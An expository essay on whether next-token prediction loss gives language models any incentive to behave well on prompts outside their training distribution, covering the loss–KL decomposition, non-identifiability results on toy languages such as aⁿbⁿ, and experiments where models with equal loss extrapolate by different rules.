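# Does next-token prediction reward generalisation beyond the training distribution?

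## Next-token loss and what lies outside the training distribution

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, or token. Developers build such models mainly by next-token prediction, in which an algorithm runs the network over enormous amounts of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the network, to give the actual next token a higher probability. People then give the model questions and documents unlike anything in that text, and it often handles them sensibly. It is an open question whether next-token prediction rewards this ability or the ability comes from something else. The answer matters because developers cannot check in advance how a model will behave in every situation it may meet.

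### From text to a loss

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens. Depending on the tokenizer, a token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. Given the tokens so far (the context, or prompt), the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities sum to one. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each of its tokens in turn, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) derives from the chain rule of probability. A next-token predictor therefore also defines a probability distribution over whole texts, and most of the theory treats it as one.

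The next-token loss is the average of minus the log probability that the model gives to each actual next token. For a text of T tokens x₁, …, x_T and a model q, it is

L = −(1/T) · Σ log q(xₜ | the tokens before xₜ).

Suppose a text has three tokens, to which the model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The negative natural logarithms of these are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which average about 0.77 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The probability of the whole text gives the same result, since it is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.1, and −ln(0.1)/3 is also about 0.77. The loss depends only on the probabilities of the actual tokens, so it would be the same however the model spread the remaining 0.75 over other tokens at the second position.

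The loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Perplexity is its exponential, here about 2.15. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats prediction and compression as equivalent, which is a standard result of coding theory, because a token with a high predicted probability can have a short code. A low loss thus means that the model could store the text in little space, but not directly that it can do anything with the text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, calls log-perplexity a prediction metric rather than a measure of success at tasks, but notes how well the two have correlated.

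### One gradient step

Training lowers the loss by many small steps. At each one the algorithm takes a batch of text, computes the average loss, and works backwards through the network's layers (backpropagation) to find how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. That list of slopes is the gradient. The algorithm then moves every parameter a little against its slope:

new parameter = old parameter − step size × slope.

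The effect is easiest to see at the network's output, where a function called softmax turns the raw score of each token in the vocabulary into a probability. The slope of the loss with respect to a token's score is the token's probability, or its probability minus one if it is the actual next token. The step therefore makes a smaller correction when the model gave the actual token a higher probability. If the model gave it 0.25, the step pushes its score up with a strength of 0.75 and pushes the other scores down with a combined strength of 0.75. If the model gave it 0.8, both strengths are only 0.2.

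Each training step computes the gradient only from contexts in the batch. But all contexts share the same parameters, so a step that improves the prediction after one sentence also changes the predictions after many others, including prompts that appear in no training text. The calculation does not measure whether those other predictions improve.

Training contexts are also always real text. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, training uses teacher forcing, which gives the model the true preceding tokens at every position, regardless of what it would have written. In use, the model continues its own output, and one odd token can lead to a context that no author would have written. The model can therefore leave the training distribution even with an ordinary prompt.

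All this describes pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers usually follow it with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and usually narrower dataset, such as instructions paired with good responses. They then use reinforcement learning or related methods to favour the responses people prefer. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage. A chatbot's good behaviour on a strange request is weak evidence about next-token prediction alone, because a later stage may have produced it.

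### The sample and the distribution behind it

Training lowers the average loss over a finite collection of text. Theorists treat that collection as a sample from a probability distribution over text, called the training distribution and written P here. The expected loss is the average over all text P could produce, weighted by probability. A large enough network could memorise its sample and still predict new text from P badly, so that its training loss is low but its expected loss is high. Good performance on new samples from P is called in-distribution generalisation.

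Since nobody can compute the expected loss for real text, developers estimate it on text kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyse such estimates for 13 OpenAI models, all measured on one fixed held-out set of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. This is striking progress at predicting OpenAI's code, but an average loss over that code does not by itself measure how well the models handle prompts unlike anything in its distribution.

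Much of the mathematical work on generalisation likewise covers only new text from the same source as the training data. Yüksel and Flammarion (2025), in *On the Sample Complexity of Next-Token Prediction*, study text from a Markov chain, a random source in which only the last few tokens affect the next. They find that the out-of-sample error has an extra term that depends on how quickly the influence of past tokens fades. Li, Jiang and colleagues, in *On the Generalization Ability of Next-Token-Prediction Pretraining*, study transformers, the usual network design for language models. They bound the gap between error on training text and error on new text in terms of the number of training sequences, their length and the number of parameters.

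The expected loss has two parts, and only one of them can shrink. Write Q for the model's distribution over texts. Adding and subtracting log P inside the average, as *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (2024) does in a short proof, gives

average of −log Q = average of −log P + average of log(P/Q),

where every average runs over texts from P. The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, H(P): the surprise that remains for a predictor that knows P exactly. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(P‖Q), the extra surprise that comes from using Q in place of P. It is never negative, and it is zero only when Q matches P on every text that P can produce. These are totals for whole texts; dividing by the length gives figures per token.

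If P gives "tea" a probability of 0.9 and "coffee" 0.1 after some context, and the model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the entropy is 0.325 nats, the expected loss is 0.362, and the KL divergence is the remaining 0.037. Better training can remove the 0.037 but not the 0.325, because the next word is uncertain even under P. For real text, nobody knows how much of the loss is entropy and how much is KL divergence. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023), which calls the KL term "excess entropy", notes that we cannot tell from the loss on a given word how much of it a better model could have avoided.

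The model with the lowest possible loss is the one that reproduces the training distribution P. The loss is an average weighted by P, and the proof that it does not depend on the model's predictions for prompts outside P starts from this weighting.

### Ways of being outside

The support of a distribution is the set of sequences it gives nonzero probability. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation means good performance on inputs that the training distribution never or almost never produces. The term covers several situations, and the loss affects performance differently in each.

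The clearest case of an input outside the training distribution is one with a probability of exactly zero. In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) use a miniature language whose only sentences are a run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's, such as aabb. No sentence begins with abaa, so that prompt lies outside the support and P defines no correct continuation for it, but a trained model will still return probabilities for the next letter. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) comes close to this in English. Its experiments train a model from scratch, letter by letter, on simple machine-written stories that should contain essentially no typing errors, and then insert errors into the test text.

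People type nearly anything, so for most strange prompts it is safer to assume a tiny but positive probability than a probability of zero. The loss then includes a term for the prompt. If a kind of prompt makes up one part in a trillion of the distribution and the model's loss on it is 20 nats too high, the expected loss rises by 0.00000000002 nats. Reizinger and colleagues treat this case separately from the zero case because the theoretical optimum is unique, but models extremely close to it can still behave very differently.

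A new task or a new period may involve only ordinary words. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a word that once signalled a negative opinion and becomes slang for something positive. Similarly, the answer to a question about who holds an office can change after an election. Here P does define a continuation, but it is the old one, so a model that matched P perfectly would give the outdated answer. A change of task can also leave the sentences looking familiar while changing the rule that connects question and answer.

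### Why the line is hard to draw for text

A string that appears nowhere in the training data need not be outside the training distribution. Most long sentences are new, and a fresh sample from P would contain new sentences of familiar kinds. To call an input OOD, one has to know something about P, and for many commercial models outsiders do not, because they can often observe the pretraining data only in part or not at all (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* also argues that OOD should be defined against more than one training distribution, since an oddly formatted coding request may resemble pretraining data but not instruction-tuning data. It therefore defines an input as OOD for a given training stage if its probability under that stage's distribution is below a chosen threshold or if it lies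 outside an estimate of that distribution's support.

Even when training data is open, researchers can mistake a test problem for a new one. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for semantic duplicates, which pose essentially the same problem as a test question in different words. Using all of the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data, they found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for about 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. No standard filter they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

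When the researchers fine-tuned models on data in which 4 items in 10,000 were synthetic duplicates of questions from MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles, accuracy on other MuSR questions rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. In their larger experiments, the gains mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks, though for MuSR that comparison is weak because Olmo 3 scores near chance on the related test. A benchmark can therefore seem to test generalisation beyond the training data when it does not.

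An input can be outside the training distribution in some respects and inside it in others. The forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment* describes a network that learns to recognise forks with three to five tines and then meets one with six. The new fork is within the range of the training examples in material, shape and lighting, but not in number of tines. Text varies in far more ways, and nobody has a full list of them. Even for four-letter strings, *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) uses an intermediate category between in and out of distribution. After training on APPL, the string PALP counts as a new combination of known parts, while APPY counts as out of distribution because it contains a new letter.

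Researchers get around the difficulty either by building small languages in which they know P exactly, or by picking real material that is plainly rare. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) uses the second approach, comparing programming tasks in esoteric languages with in-distribution tasks in mainstream ones. Small languages allow firm conclusions, but only about a setting that resembles the internet very little. Rare material provides a realistic setting, though researchers still have to judge how far the inputs lie outside the training distribution.

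### Three senses of "incentive"

The loss is a number, so it "rewards" something only metaphorically. The metaphor can stand for three different claims, which an example from arithmetic helps to separate. Suppose the training distribution P contains sums of two numbers below 1,000, and the prompt of interest is a sum of two five-digit numbers, which P never produces.

The loss gives a model a direct incentive to behave well on an input if behaving well there lowers the loss. We can test for this without a training run by calculating, for example, whether a model's expected loss changes when only its answers to five-digit sums change.

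Next-token prediction gives an indirect incentive to learn a general rule when the rule is the easiest way to lower the loss on the training distribution. A network could in principle store all 1,000,000 sums that P contains. Adding digit by digit and carrying takes much less storage, and it also handles sums that happened to be missing from the sample. If limited capacity or a steady supply of fresh data makes memorising the sums unworkable, learning the rule becomes the better way to lower the loss, and competence on five-digit sums may follow as a side effect. Researchers can test this by making memorising harder or easier and measuring performance outside the distribution. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports an experiment of roughly this form, in which small models could rely either on a rule or on associations between particular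 tokens and their roles. The test prompts reversed the associations. Models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed when the associations had been perfect in training, while models with a larger vocabulary passed at every strength of association. More varied data evidently helped, but this result alone cannot show that it helped by making the rule an easier way to lower the loss.

The remaining sense is selection by inductive bias among solutions with equal loss. Inductive bias is anything besides the data that makes a training process favour some solutions over others, such as the network's architecture, the starting values of its parameters, the optimiser (the algorithm that carries out the gradient steps), or a deliberate addition like weight decay, which steadily pulls all parameters toward zero. Implicit bias is the part that comes from the optimiser without being written into the loss.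 In the arithmetic example, one program carries digits for numbers of any length, and another does so up to three digits and outputs "0" for everything longer. They agree on every sum that P produces, so their losses are identical. To find out what decides between them, an experimenter has to keep the data and the loss function fixed, vary the optimiser or the architecture, and compare networks that have reached the same loss value. A bias found this way may consistently favour either program, including the one people don't want.

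## The argument that the loss is indifferent to unseen prompts

The equal losses of the two addition programs illustrate a general argument. Its modest form is that a finite sample of text does not determine what a model will do with text outside the sample. Its strong form is that the loss would not depend on how a model completes prompts that P never produces, even with unlimited text from P and a model that matches P perfectly.

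### Many functions fit the same sample

A training set fixes a function's values only on the inputs it contains. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that, for any data, any number of classifiers (functions that sort inputs into categories) can fit the data perfectly but behave differently on unseen cases. This would matter little if real networks could represent only a few of those functions. Researchers used to attribute neural networks' good test results either to the network's design or to regularisation, meaning additions to training, such as weight decay, that discourage complicated solutions.

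Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested that view in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten categories such as cats and trucks, replaced every training label with a random one, and trained standard image networks without changing any settings. The labels now had no connection to the pictures, so a network could fit them only by memorising. One network with about 1.65 million parameters matched 100% of the random training labels. It scored 9.78% on test pictures, about what guessing gives with ten categories. With the true labels and no regularisation, the same network also scored 100% in training, but 85.75% on the test. Adding weight decay and random cropping raised this to 89.05%, so regularisation accounted for only a small part of the test accuracy. On ImageNet, a much larger set, a network fitted 95.2% of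 about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

The experiment compares networks trained on different labels, so it does not directly show that two networks can fit the same training labels and disagree on other inputs. A theorem in the same paper implies that they can. It states that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can produce any labels on n inputs of d numbers each. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures, each made of 3,072 colour values. Taking all 60,000 pictures as the inputs gives 123,072 parameters, so a network of that size can get every training label right and every test label wrong.

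Classical learning theory guarantees a small gap between training and test error when the set of functions that training can reach is simple enough. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that this can't be why the image networks did well, because the same networks could also fit random labels. The popular alternative explanation is that training favours simple functions among the many that fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no known theorem connects the simplicity of an individual function to good results on new data, so this explanation is incomplete without a reason why simplicity helps.

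### What no-free-lunch theorems establish

The no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results from the 1990s, seem to make predicting unseen cases hopeless. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose someone has tasted six kinds and wants to predict whether the other two are tasty. Each of the two is either tasty or not, so there are four possibilities. Any prediction is entirely right under one of them, half right under two, and entirely wrong under one. Averaged over the four, every prediction method has an error of one half, including a method that predicts the opposite of whatever the data suggest.

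The No Free Lunch theorems count only errors outside the training set. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains that a method's ability to reproduce its training set is usually not of interest and could make the comparison between methods misleading. The paper therefore examines exactly the cases where the training data do not determine a learner's predictions.

It does not follow that all learning methods are equally good, because the average treats every way of labelling the unseen cases as equally likely, whatever the labels of the seen ones. That amounts to assuming that each unseen label is a fair coin toss, which nobody can learn to predict. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore describe assuming a uniform average as assuming that learning is impossible. Their criticism still allows the weaker conclusion that any procedure that goes from data alone to predictions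 must have some inductive bias, which can suit one world and not another. A language model's good behaviour on unseen prompts therefore cannot come from the training text alone, but it need not be a matter of luck, since language and the world have regularities that a bias can match.

### The version that survives unlimited data

More data shrinks the set of unseen cases, and one might hope that in the limit nothing remains undetermined. The formula for the expected loss shows why this fails. Its reducible part, the KL divergence between P and the model Q, splits into one term for each prompt s:

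KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(s) · KL(P(next token | s) ‖ Q(next token | s)).

Here P(s) is the probability that a text from P begins with s. Each term is the model's error on that prompt multiplied by how often the prompt occurs. The argument rests on three premises:

1. The expected loss weights the error on each prompt by the prompt's probability under P.
2. P gives some prompts a probability of zero.
3. A model's completions of those prompts can change while all its other predictions stay the same.

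If all three hold, two models can behave quite differently on the zero-probability prompts and still have exactly the same expected loss. More data cannot distinguish them, because the expected loss is already the exact average over P. The quality of the models makes no difference either, because the loss on each of these prompts is multiplied by zero.

Reizinger and colleagues work this out for aⁿbⁿ, the language in which a run of a's is followed by an equally long run of b's. They describe it as the intersection of two rules: the numbers of a's and b's match (R1), and no a ever follows a b (R2). The prompt abaa breaks R2, and no completion can fix that, but a completion can still satisfy R1. For example, adding bb gives abaabb, which has three of each letter. Models that agree on the prompts that can begin a string in the language all have the same loss, whether they continue abaa with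 bb, add a single b and stop, or keep writing a's.

Reizinger and colleagues test their models on all 256 strings of eight letters, each a or b. Only five of these, from aaaabbbb to aaaaaaaa, can begin a sentence of the training language, so the loss does not constrain how the models complete the other 251.

*Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (2024) uses the term "rule extrapolation" for cases where a model keeps to R1 on a prompt that has already broken R2. P does not determine a correct answer to such a prompt, although the term suggests that there is one. For example, a model can balance the prompt bbaab by adding an a. The result, bbaaba, has three of each letter, but the added a comes after a b, which R2 forbids. Anyone who counts this as a success has decided that matching the numbers matters more than keeping the order. People have similar expectations about what makes a good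 answer to most real prompts, and these too come from outside the training distribution.

Statisticians use the term non-identifiability when no amount of a given kind of data can distinguish models that differ in some respect. The aⁿbⁿ case is an example of *functional* non-identifiability, meaning that the distribution over whole texts does not determine the model's predictions after every prompt. Reizinger and colleagues use this to separate two research questions. Theorists have mostly asked whether networks that fit their training data perfectly also predict new samples from P well. The other question is how models extrapolate in the saturation regime, where they have reached the lowest possible loss on held-out text too. These models already predict new samples from P well, but they can still differ in how they extrapolate.

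### Prompts that are merely rare

Most strange prompts in real text are rare rather than impossible, and the weighting in the formula makes errors on them very cheap. Take a group of prompts with a total probability of 10⁻⁹ and two possible answers, one of which has a true probability of 0.9. Suppose a model gives that answer a probability of 0.01, so that it is almost always wrong. Its error on these prompts is

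0.9 · ln(0.9/0.01) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.99) ≈ 3.8 nats,

which is large. Multiplied by 10⁻⁹, it adds 3.8 × 10⁻⁹ nats to the expected loss per text. Measuring this would be hopeless in practice. A held-out set of a million texts has about a 99.9% chance of containing none of these prompts, and then the measured loss of the bad model is exactly the same as that of a model that gets them right.

Reizinger and colleagues call a property *ε-non-identifiable* if the training distribution has it but some model within a KL divergence of ε does not. Their main example is in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without a change to its parameters. Given "Gandhi was Indian", "Jefferson was American" and a third name, a model that learns in context will continue with a nationality. In-context learning is one of the most useful abilities of large language models,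 but such prompts are rare in ordinary text.

The proof uses a simplified source of text, a mixture of hidden Markov models. For each document, the source samples a hidden "concept", such as the link between people and their nationalities. It then moves randomly between hidden states, with probabilities set by the concept, and emits a token at each state. A prompt consists of n input-output pairs, each followed by a separator token, and then a test input. Xie and colleagues had already proved in 2022 that, under certain conditions, a perfect model of such a source learns in context, meaning that after enough examples its most likely answer is the correct one for the concept behind the prompt.

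Proposition 3.1 of Reizinger and colleagues shows that the requirement of a perfect match to P cannot be relaxed to an almost perfect one. For every ε above zero and every sufficiently large number of examples n, there is a model whose KL divergence from P is at most ε and whose most likely answer after n examples is wrong.

The new model copies P everywhere except in the last step, where it answers a prompt with n examples. There it replaces the probabilities of the two most likely answers with their average, then shifts a tiny amount from the right answer to the runner-up. If P gives the right answer 0.7 and the runner-up 0.2, the new model gives the right answer just under 0.45 and the runner-up just over 0.45, so the runner-up becomes the most likely answer. This raises the loss on that prompt by about 0.15 nats. If the shift is small enough, such a change never raises the loss by much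 more than ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

The total added loss vanishes because the prompts are rare. A text has the format of a prompt only if the separator appears in the right place n times in a row. Reizinger and colleagues assume that the probability of moving to a separator is always below some number c < 1, and conclude that the prompts have a combined probability of at most cⁿ. With c = 0.5 and n = 30 examples, that is less than one in a billion, and the added loss is smaller still.

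Proposition 3.1 uses a different faulty model for each number of examples, but the added loss shrinks so fast that a single model could give wrong answers at every length beyond some point with only slightly more loss. The faulty model is also nearly undecided between the two answers, but the example with 3.8 nats shows that confident errors on rare prompts add little loss too. More importantly, the proposition proves only that such models exist. The proof gives no reason to expect that training a network would produce one, and real language models do learn in context.

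### Why an indifferent loss does not mean indifferent training

The weighting of errors by probability is a matter of arithmetic, but the other two premises are open to dispute.

If P gives every finite text a positive probability, every term in the formula has a positive weight. The KL divergence is then zero only for a model that matches P after every possible prompt. This makes the optimum unique, so functional non-identifiability disappears.

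A unique optimum does not guarantee sensible answers to strange prompts, because it reproduces whatever P puts after them, which may be more keyboard noise or a confused reply. Real models also stop short of the optimum. If a model's KL divergence is ε, the formula allows its error on a prompt s to be as large as ε/P(s). For an ε of 0.001 nats and a prompt with a probability of 10⁻⁹, the limit is a million nats, which is too large to constrain the model in practice. Reizinger and colleagues note that even fairly small transformers learn in context, although their test loss is at best near the optimum. A theorem about models exactly at the optimum therefore cannot explain their in-context learning. Reizinger and colleagues suggest that inductive biases determine which of the many models with nearly the same loss training produces.

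Rare prompts can matter more to training than their share of the loss suggests. When a prompt with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears in the training data, its gradient is not scaled down by that probability. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.01, the gradient on that token's score has a magnitude of 0.99, divided only by the batch size. A corpus of ten billion texts would contain such a prompt about ten times, so it would lead to few corrections, but each could be strong. Prompts that never appear lead to no direct corrections.

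The premise that completions of unseen prompts can vary freely is true of abstract functions, and Zhang and colleagues prove that it also holds for sufficiently large networks on any finite set of inputs. But their theorem only establishes that such networks exist. In training, the same parameters produce the answers to seen and unseen prompts, so learning the seen ones also affects the answers to the unseen ones.

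Suppose the only training example is that the input 2 should give 6. One learner multiplies its input by a single adjustable number w. Fitting the example requires w = 3, so the learner outputs 15 for the input 5. Another learner keeps a table with a separate adjustable entry for each input. Training sets the entry for 2 to 6 and leaves the entry for 5 at its starting value. The loss has no term for the input 5 in either case, yet only the first learner extrapolates. A neural network is somewhere between the two, because it has enough parameters to behave like a table but shares them across inputs, as the multiplier does.

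Sharing parameters also means that two networks can compute the same function but respond differently to further training. Reizinger and colleagues call this *parameter non-identifiability*. For example, a model that multiplies its input by w · v gives the same answers with w = v = 1 as with w = 4, v = 0.25. But a small gradient step changes the product in proportion to w² + v², which is 2 for the first model and about 16 for the second, so the second learns about eight times as fast from the same example. In a large network, such differences can affect which other answers change during training, and neither the loss nor any test of the model's current answers would reveal them.

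The argument shows that next-token prediction gives no direct incentive to behave well on zero-probability prompts, and only a tiny one on very rare prompts. It doesn't show how training affects behaviour on those prompts, because the optimiser can settle on one solution even if the loss doesn't prefer it. For example, transformers trained on aⁿbⁿ follow the matching rule on zero-probability prompts far more often than untrained ones.

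### Assumptions that make extrapolation determinate

The multiplier extrapolates in a definite way because its designer allowed only one kind of function. The same can be done for language models by restricting the class of models so that agreement on the training support forces agreement elsewhere. In *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consider pairs of models in a class that give identical predictions on every training prompt. They define the class's *extrapolation uncertainty* as the most that any such pair can disagree on a prompt within distance δ of the training prompts. They measure disagreement by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' next-token probabilities and runs from 0 to 1. If the uncertainty is zero at every distance, the class is *extrapolable*, which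 means that the training data determine the model's predictions on unseen prompts, though those predictions may still be wrong.

Both in training and in use, their method replaces each prompt with a random variation before the model receives it, for instance by inserting synonyms of some of its words. The central theorem assumes that every unseen prompt has exactly the same distribution of variations as some training prompt. The model then cannot distinguish the two prompts and must treat them alike, so the uncertainty is zero.

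The language aⁿbⁿ shows how much the argument depends on this assumption. Suppose the variation shuffles the letters of the prompt, so that the model can use only the numbers of a's and b's. These numbers are enough to continue every sentence of the language correctly. The model cannot distinguish the impossible prompt abbaa from aaabb, so it adds one b and stops, which gives three of each letter. Now suppose the variation instead deletes everything before the last a that directly follows a b. This changes no genuine prompt, so it also permits a perfect fit. But it shortens abbaa to aa, and any completion of aa that obeys the language leaves the full string with one more b than a. For example, adding bb gives three a's and four b's. Both designs reach the lowest possible loss, but only the first obeys R1 after abbaa. The designer has to choose between them because the training data does not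 favour either.

Under weaker assumptions, Cen and colleagues prove that the uncertainty is bounded, but not that it disappears. If the perturbation replaces each token with probability β, the uncertainty is at most 2(1 − β) for prompts one token away from the training support. Disagreement cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only when β is above one half, and replacing tokens at that rate would destroy most of a real prompt. In their experiments on real text, they insert synonyms at an intensity of only 0.025, so this bound does not explain the results.

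The experiments provide mixed evidence about extrapolation. In a simulation, Cen and colleagues generate 500 short sequences in which each token depends only on the one before, and measure the error in predicting what follows tokens absent from the training sequences. Perturbation reduces this error, especially with large vocabularies. But the researchers draw the probabilities of what follows each token independently, so the training sequences contain no information about what follows an absent token, and perturbation can only have made the model better at guessing without that information.

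The experiments on real text use models trained on WikiText-2, a small set of Wikipedia articles, and measure how closely generated text resembles human text with Mauve, a score where higher is better. For GPT-2, perturbation raises the score from 0.47 to 0.57 on WebText, a set of web pages, and from 0.74 to 0.89 on new text from WikiText-2. The gain is larger on WikiText-2, the training source, so it need not reflect better extrapolation specifically. In another WebText comparison, perturbing only during training or only during use brought no significant improvement.

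A follow-up by an overlapping team, Cen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Perturbations to Extrapolate Your LLM*, trains a small network to choose the perturbations. These are now changes to the lists of numbers that represent the tokens inside the model, rather than changes of words. The follow-up reports perplexity, for which lower is better. On WebText, after training on WikiText-2, the results are:

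| Base model | No perturbation | Earlier word-level method | Random noise | Learned perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 226 | 251 | 204 | 104 |
| Qwen3 | 156 | 191 | 129 | 99 |
| GPT-Neo | 110 | 131 | 68 | 66 |

The earlier method worsens prediction for all three models here, and in 17 of the study's 18 combinations of model and test set. Learned perturbation improves prediction considerably, though for GPT-Neo plain random noise does almost as well. The gains come with worse results on familiar text. For Qwen3, the Mauve score on WikiText-2 falls from 0.76 to about 0.5.

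The test text may also have been less unfamiliar to the models than it seems. Without perturbation, Qwen3 has a perplexity of 40 on computer code and 97 on new text from WikiText-2. A model trained only on Wikipedia articles would be unlikely to predict code better than Wikipedia, so the models had probably started from weights trained on much broader text. If so, perturbation may have helped mainly by keeping the narrow training on WikiText-2 from weakening abilities they already had.

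## Models with equal loss and different behaviour

The proof that models with equal loss can behave differently does not show whether training real networks ever produces such models. Experimenters can test this by training several networks to the same loss and comparing them on something the loss does not measure.

### Completing impossible prompts

Reizinger and colleagues trained a transformer on aⁿbⁿ and measured how often it completed the impossible eight-letter prompts so that the numbers of a's and b's matched. The average success rate was 43.7% over 20 training runs with different random seeds. Before training it was zero, which the researchers treat as chance.

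Reizinger and colleagues also trained two models with an extra term in the loss, which gave an "oracle" model helpful examples and an "adversarial" model poisoned ones. Both reached the same minimal test loss as the ordinarily trained model, but the three models' success rates on the impossible prompts were very different. Gradient descent can therefore reach models that have equal ordinary loss and extrapolate in opposite ways. However, it needed the extra term to reach two of them, so those two runs don't show what ordinary training produces. The ordinary runs are better evidence of that, and Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% success rate in those runs to inductive bias.

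Zero is a low baseline for judging how strong this bias is. Of the 251 impossible prompts, 69 already contain four of each letter, so a model that always stopped immediately would succeed on 27% of the prompts. Another 89 contain more a's than b's, so the model only has to add b's, as in genuine strings. The other 93 contain more b's, so success requires writing an a after a b, which never happens in the training text. A model that never did this could succeed on at most 63% of the prompts. The trained transformers did better than a model that always stops, but fell well short of applying the matching rule to every prompt.

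### Identical training, different rules

Models trained with the same unmodified loss can extrapolate differently. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) studied 79 transformers that differed essentially only in their random seed, which set their starting parameters and the order of their training examples. Each had six layers and about 19 million parameters, and learned to turn English statements into yes/no questions using a vocabulary of 71 tokens.

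For example, "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" becomes "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" Two rules produce this question. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, while the hierarchical rule, which English speakers follow, moves the auxiliary of the main clause. In all the training sentences, the first auxiliary was also the main clause's, so the two rules gave the same answer. They differ on "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the linear rule produces a question starting with "Doesn't" and the hierarchical rule produces one starting with "Does".

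All 79 models had perfect accuracy on new sentences of the kind they were trained on. On sentences like the one about the unicorn, they split into one cluster that followed the linear rule and another that followed the hierarchical rule. Perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee equal loss, because two models can choose the same word with different confidence. But since the two rules agree on every sentence in the training distribution, a model can reach the lowest possible loss by following either.

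The models also differed internally, even on familiar sentences. Attention heads control how much the network draws on each earlier token, and Li and colleagues looked for heads that focused on the main clause's auxiliary just before the question began. Of the models with such a head in their first three layers, 76% followed the hierarchical rule on the new sentences, and 85% of the hierarchical models had one. Disabling heads did not change which rule the models followed, so this attention pattern is a sign of the rule but probably not its mechanism. It still predicts better than chance how a model will extrapolate, which the model's accuracy on familiar sentences does not.

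A network can also use a different rule on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as acceptable or not. The acceptable training strings were properly nested, and the others had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could classify them all correctly by either checking the nesting or comparing the two totals. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on strings of this kind. They were then tested on strings such as "())(", where the totals match but the nesting is wrong.

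Some models accepted these strings, as the counting rule requires, and others mostly rejected them. But 18 of the single-layer models accepted a string whenever its first symbol was an opening bracket. On the training distribution, that rule would accept half of the unacceptable strings, so these models must have relied on something else there. Li and colleagues suspect that the models learned the rule early in training and later learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. These networks are classifiers, not next-token predictors, but their behaviour is a reason not to assume that a model must extrapolate by one of the rules that explain its success in training.

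### The same predictions with different internal features

Models with equal loss can also differ in how well they learn new tasks. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) studied this in the saturation regime, where loss is as low as possible. They generated the text artificially so that they could calculate this minimum. They trained the models on masked-word prediction, in which a network fills in a hidden word using the words on both sides, rather than on next-token prediction.

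| Source of the text | Networks | Lowest possible loss | Later task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A randomly generated grammar | Transformers | 3.196 | Identify the grammatical category at a given place in a sentence's structure |
| A hidden Markov model | LSTMs, an older design | 3.758 | Identify the hidden state at a given position |
| OPT, a language model, limited to 2,000 common tokens | Transformers | 1.865 | Two standard English tests, QNLI and SST-2 |

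The transformers had between 2 million and 730 million parameters, and the LSTMs between 10 million and 135 million. Liu and colleagues measured performance on the later ("downstream") tasks by either fine-tuning the whole network or training only a linear classifier on its internal features. They found three ways to produce models with the same pretraining loss but different downstream accuracy.

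The simplest way to get different downstream accuracy at the same loss is to keep training. Downstream accuracy went on rising after the loss had levelled off, both for a 41-million-parameter model trained on the grammar and for a 235-million-parameter model trained on OPT's text. Another way is to use a larger network. Larger models did better downstream than smaller ones with almost the same loss. A large network could contain an exact copy of a small one, with all its other parameters at zero, and would then have the same loss and downstream accuracy as the small one. Training could have produced that copy but did not, so the improvement is not simply due to what a larger network can represent. The third way is to add an adversarial objective, intended to damage downstream performance while leaving the pretraining loss unchanged. The resulting models did worse downstream than normally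 trained ones.

With longer training and larger networks, the losses were only nearly equal, so slightly better prediction might explain part of the improvement. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by also comparing trained networks with a "look-up table", an imaginary model whose internal features are just the correct probabilities for the hidden word. No model can have a lower loss, but a linear classifier did worse with these features than with those of trained networks. Training evidently gives a network useful features that perfect prediction does not require.

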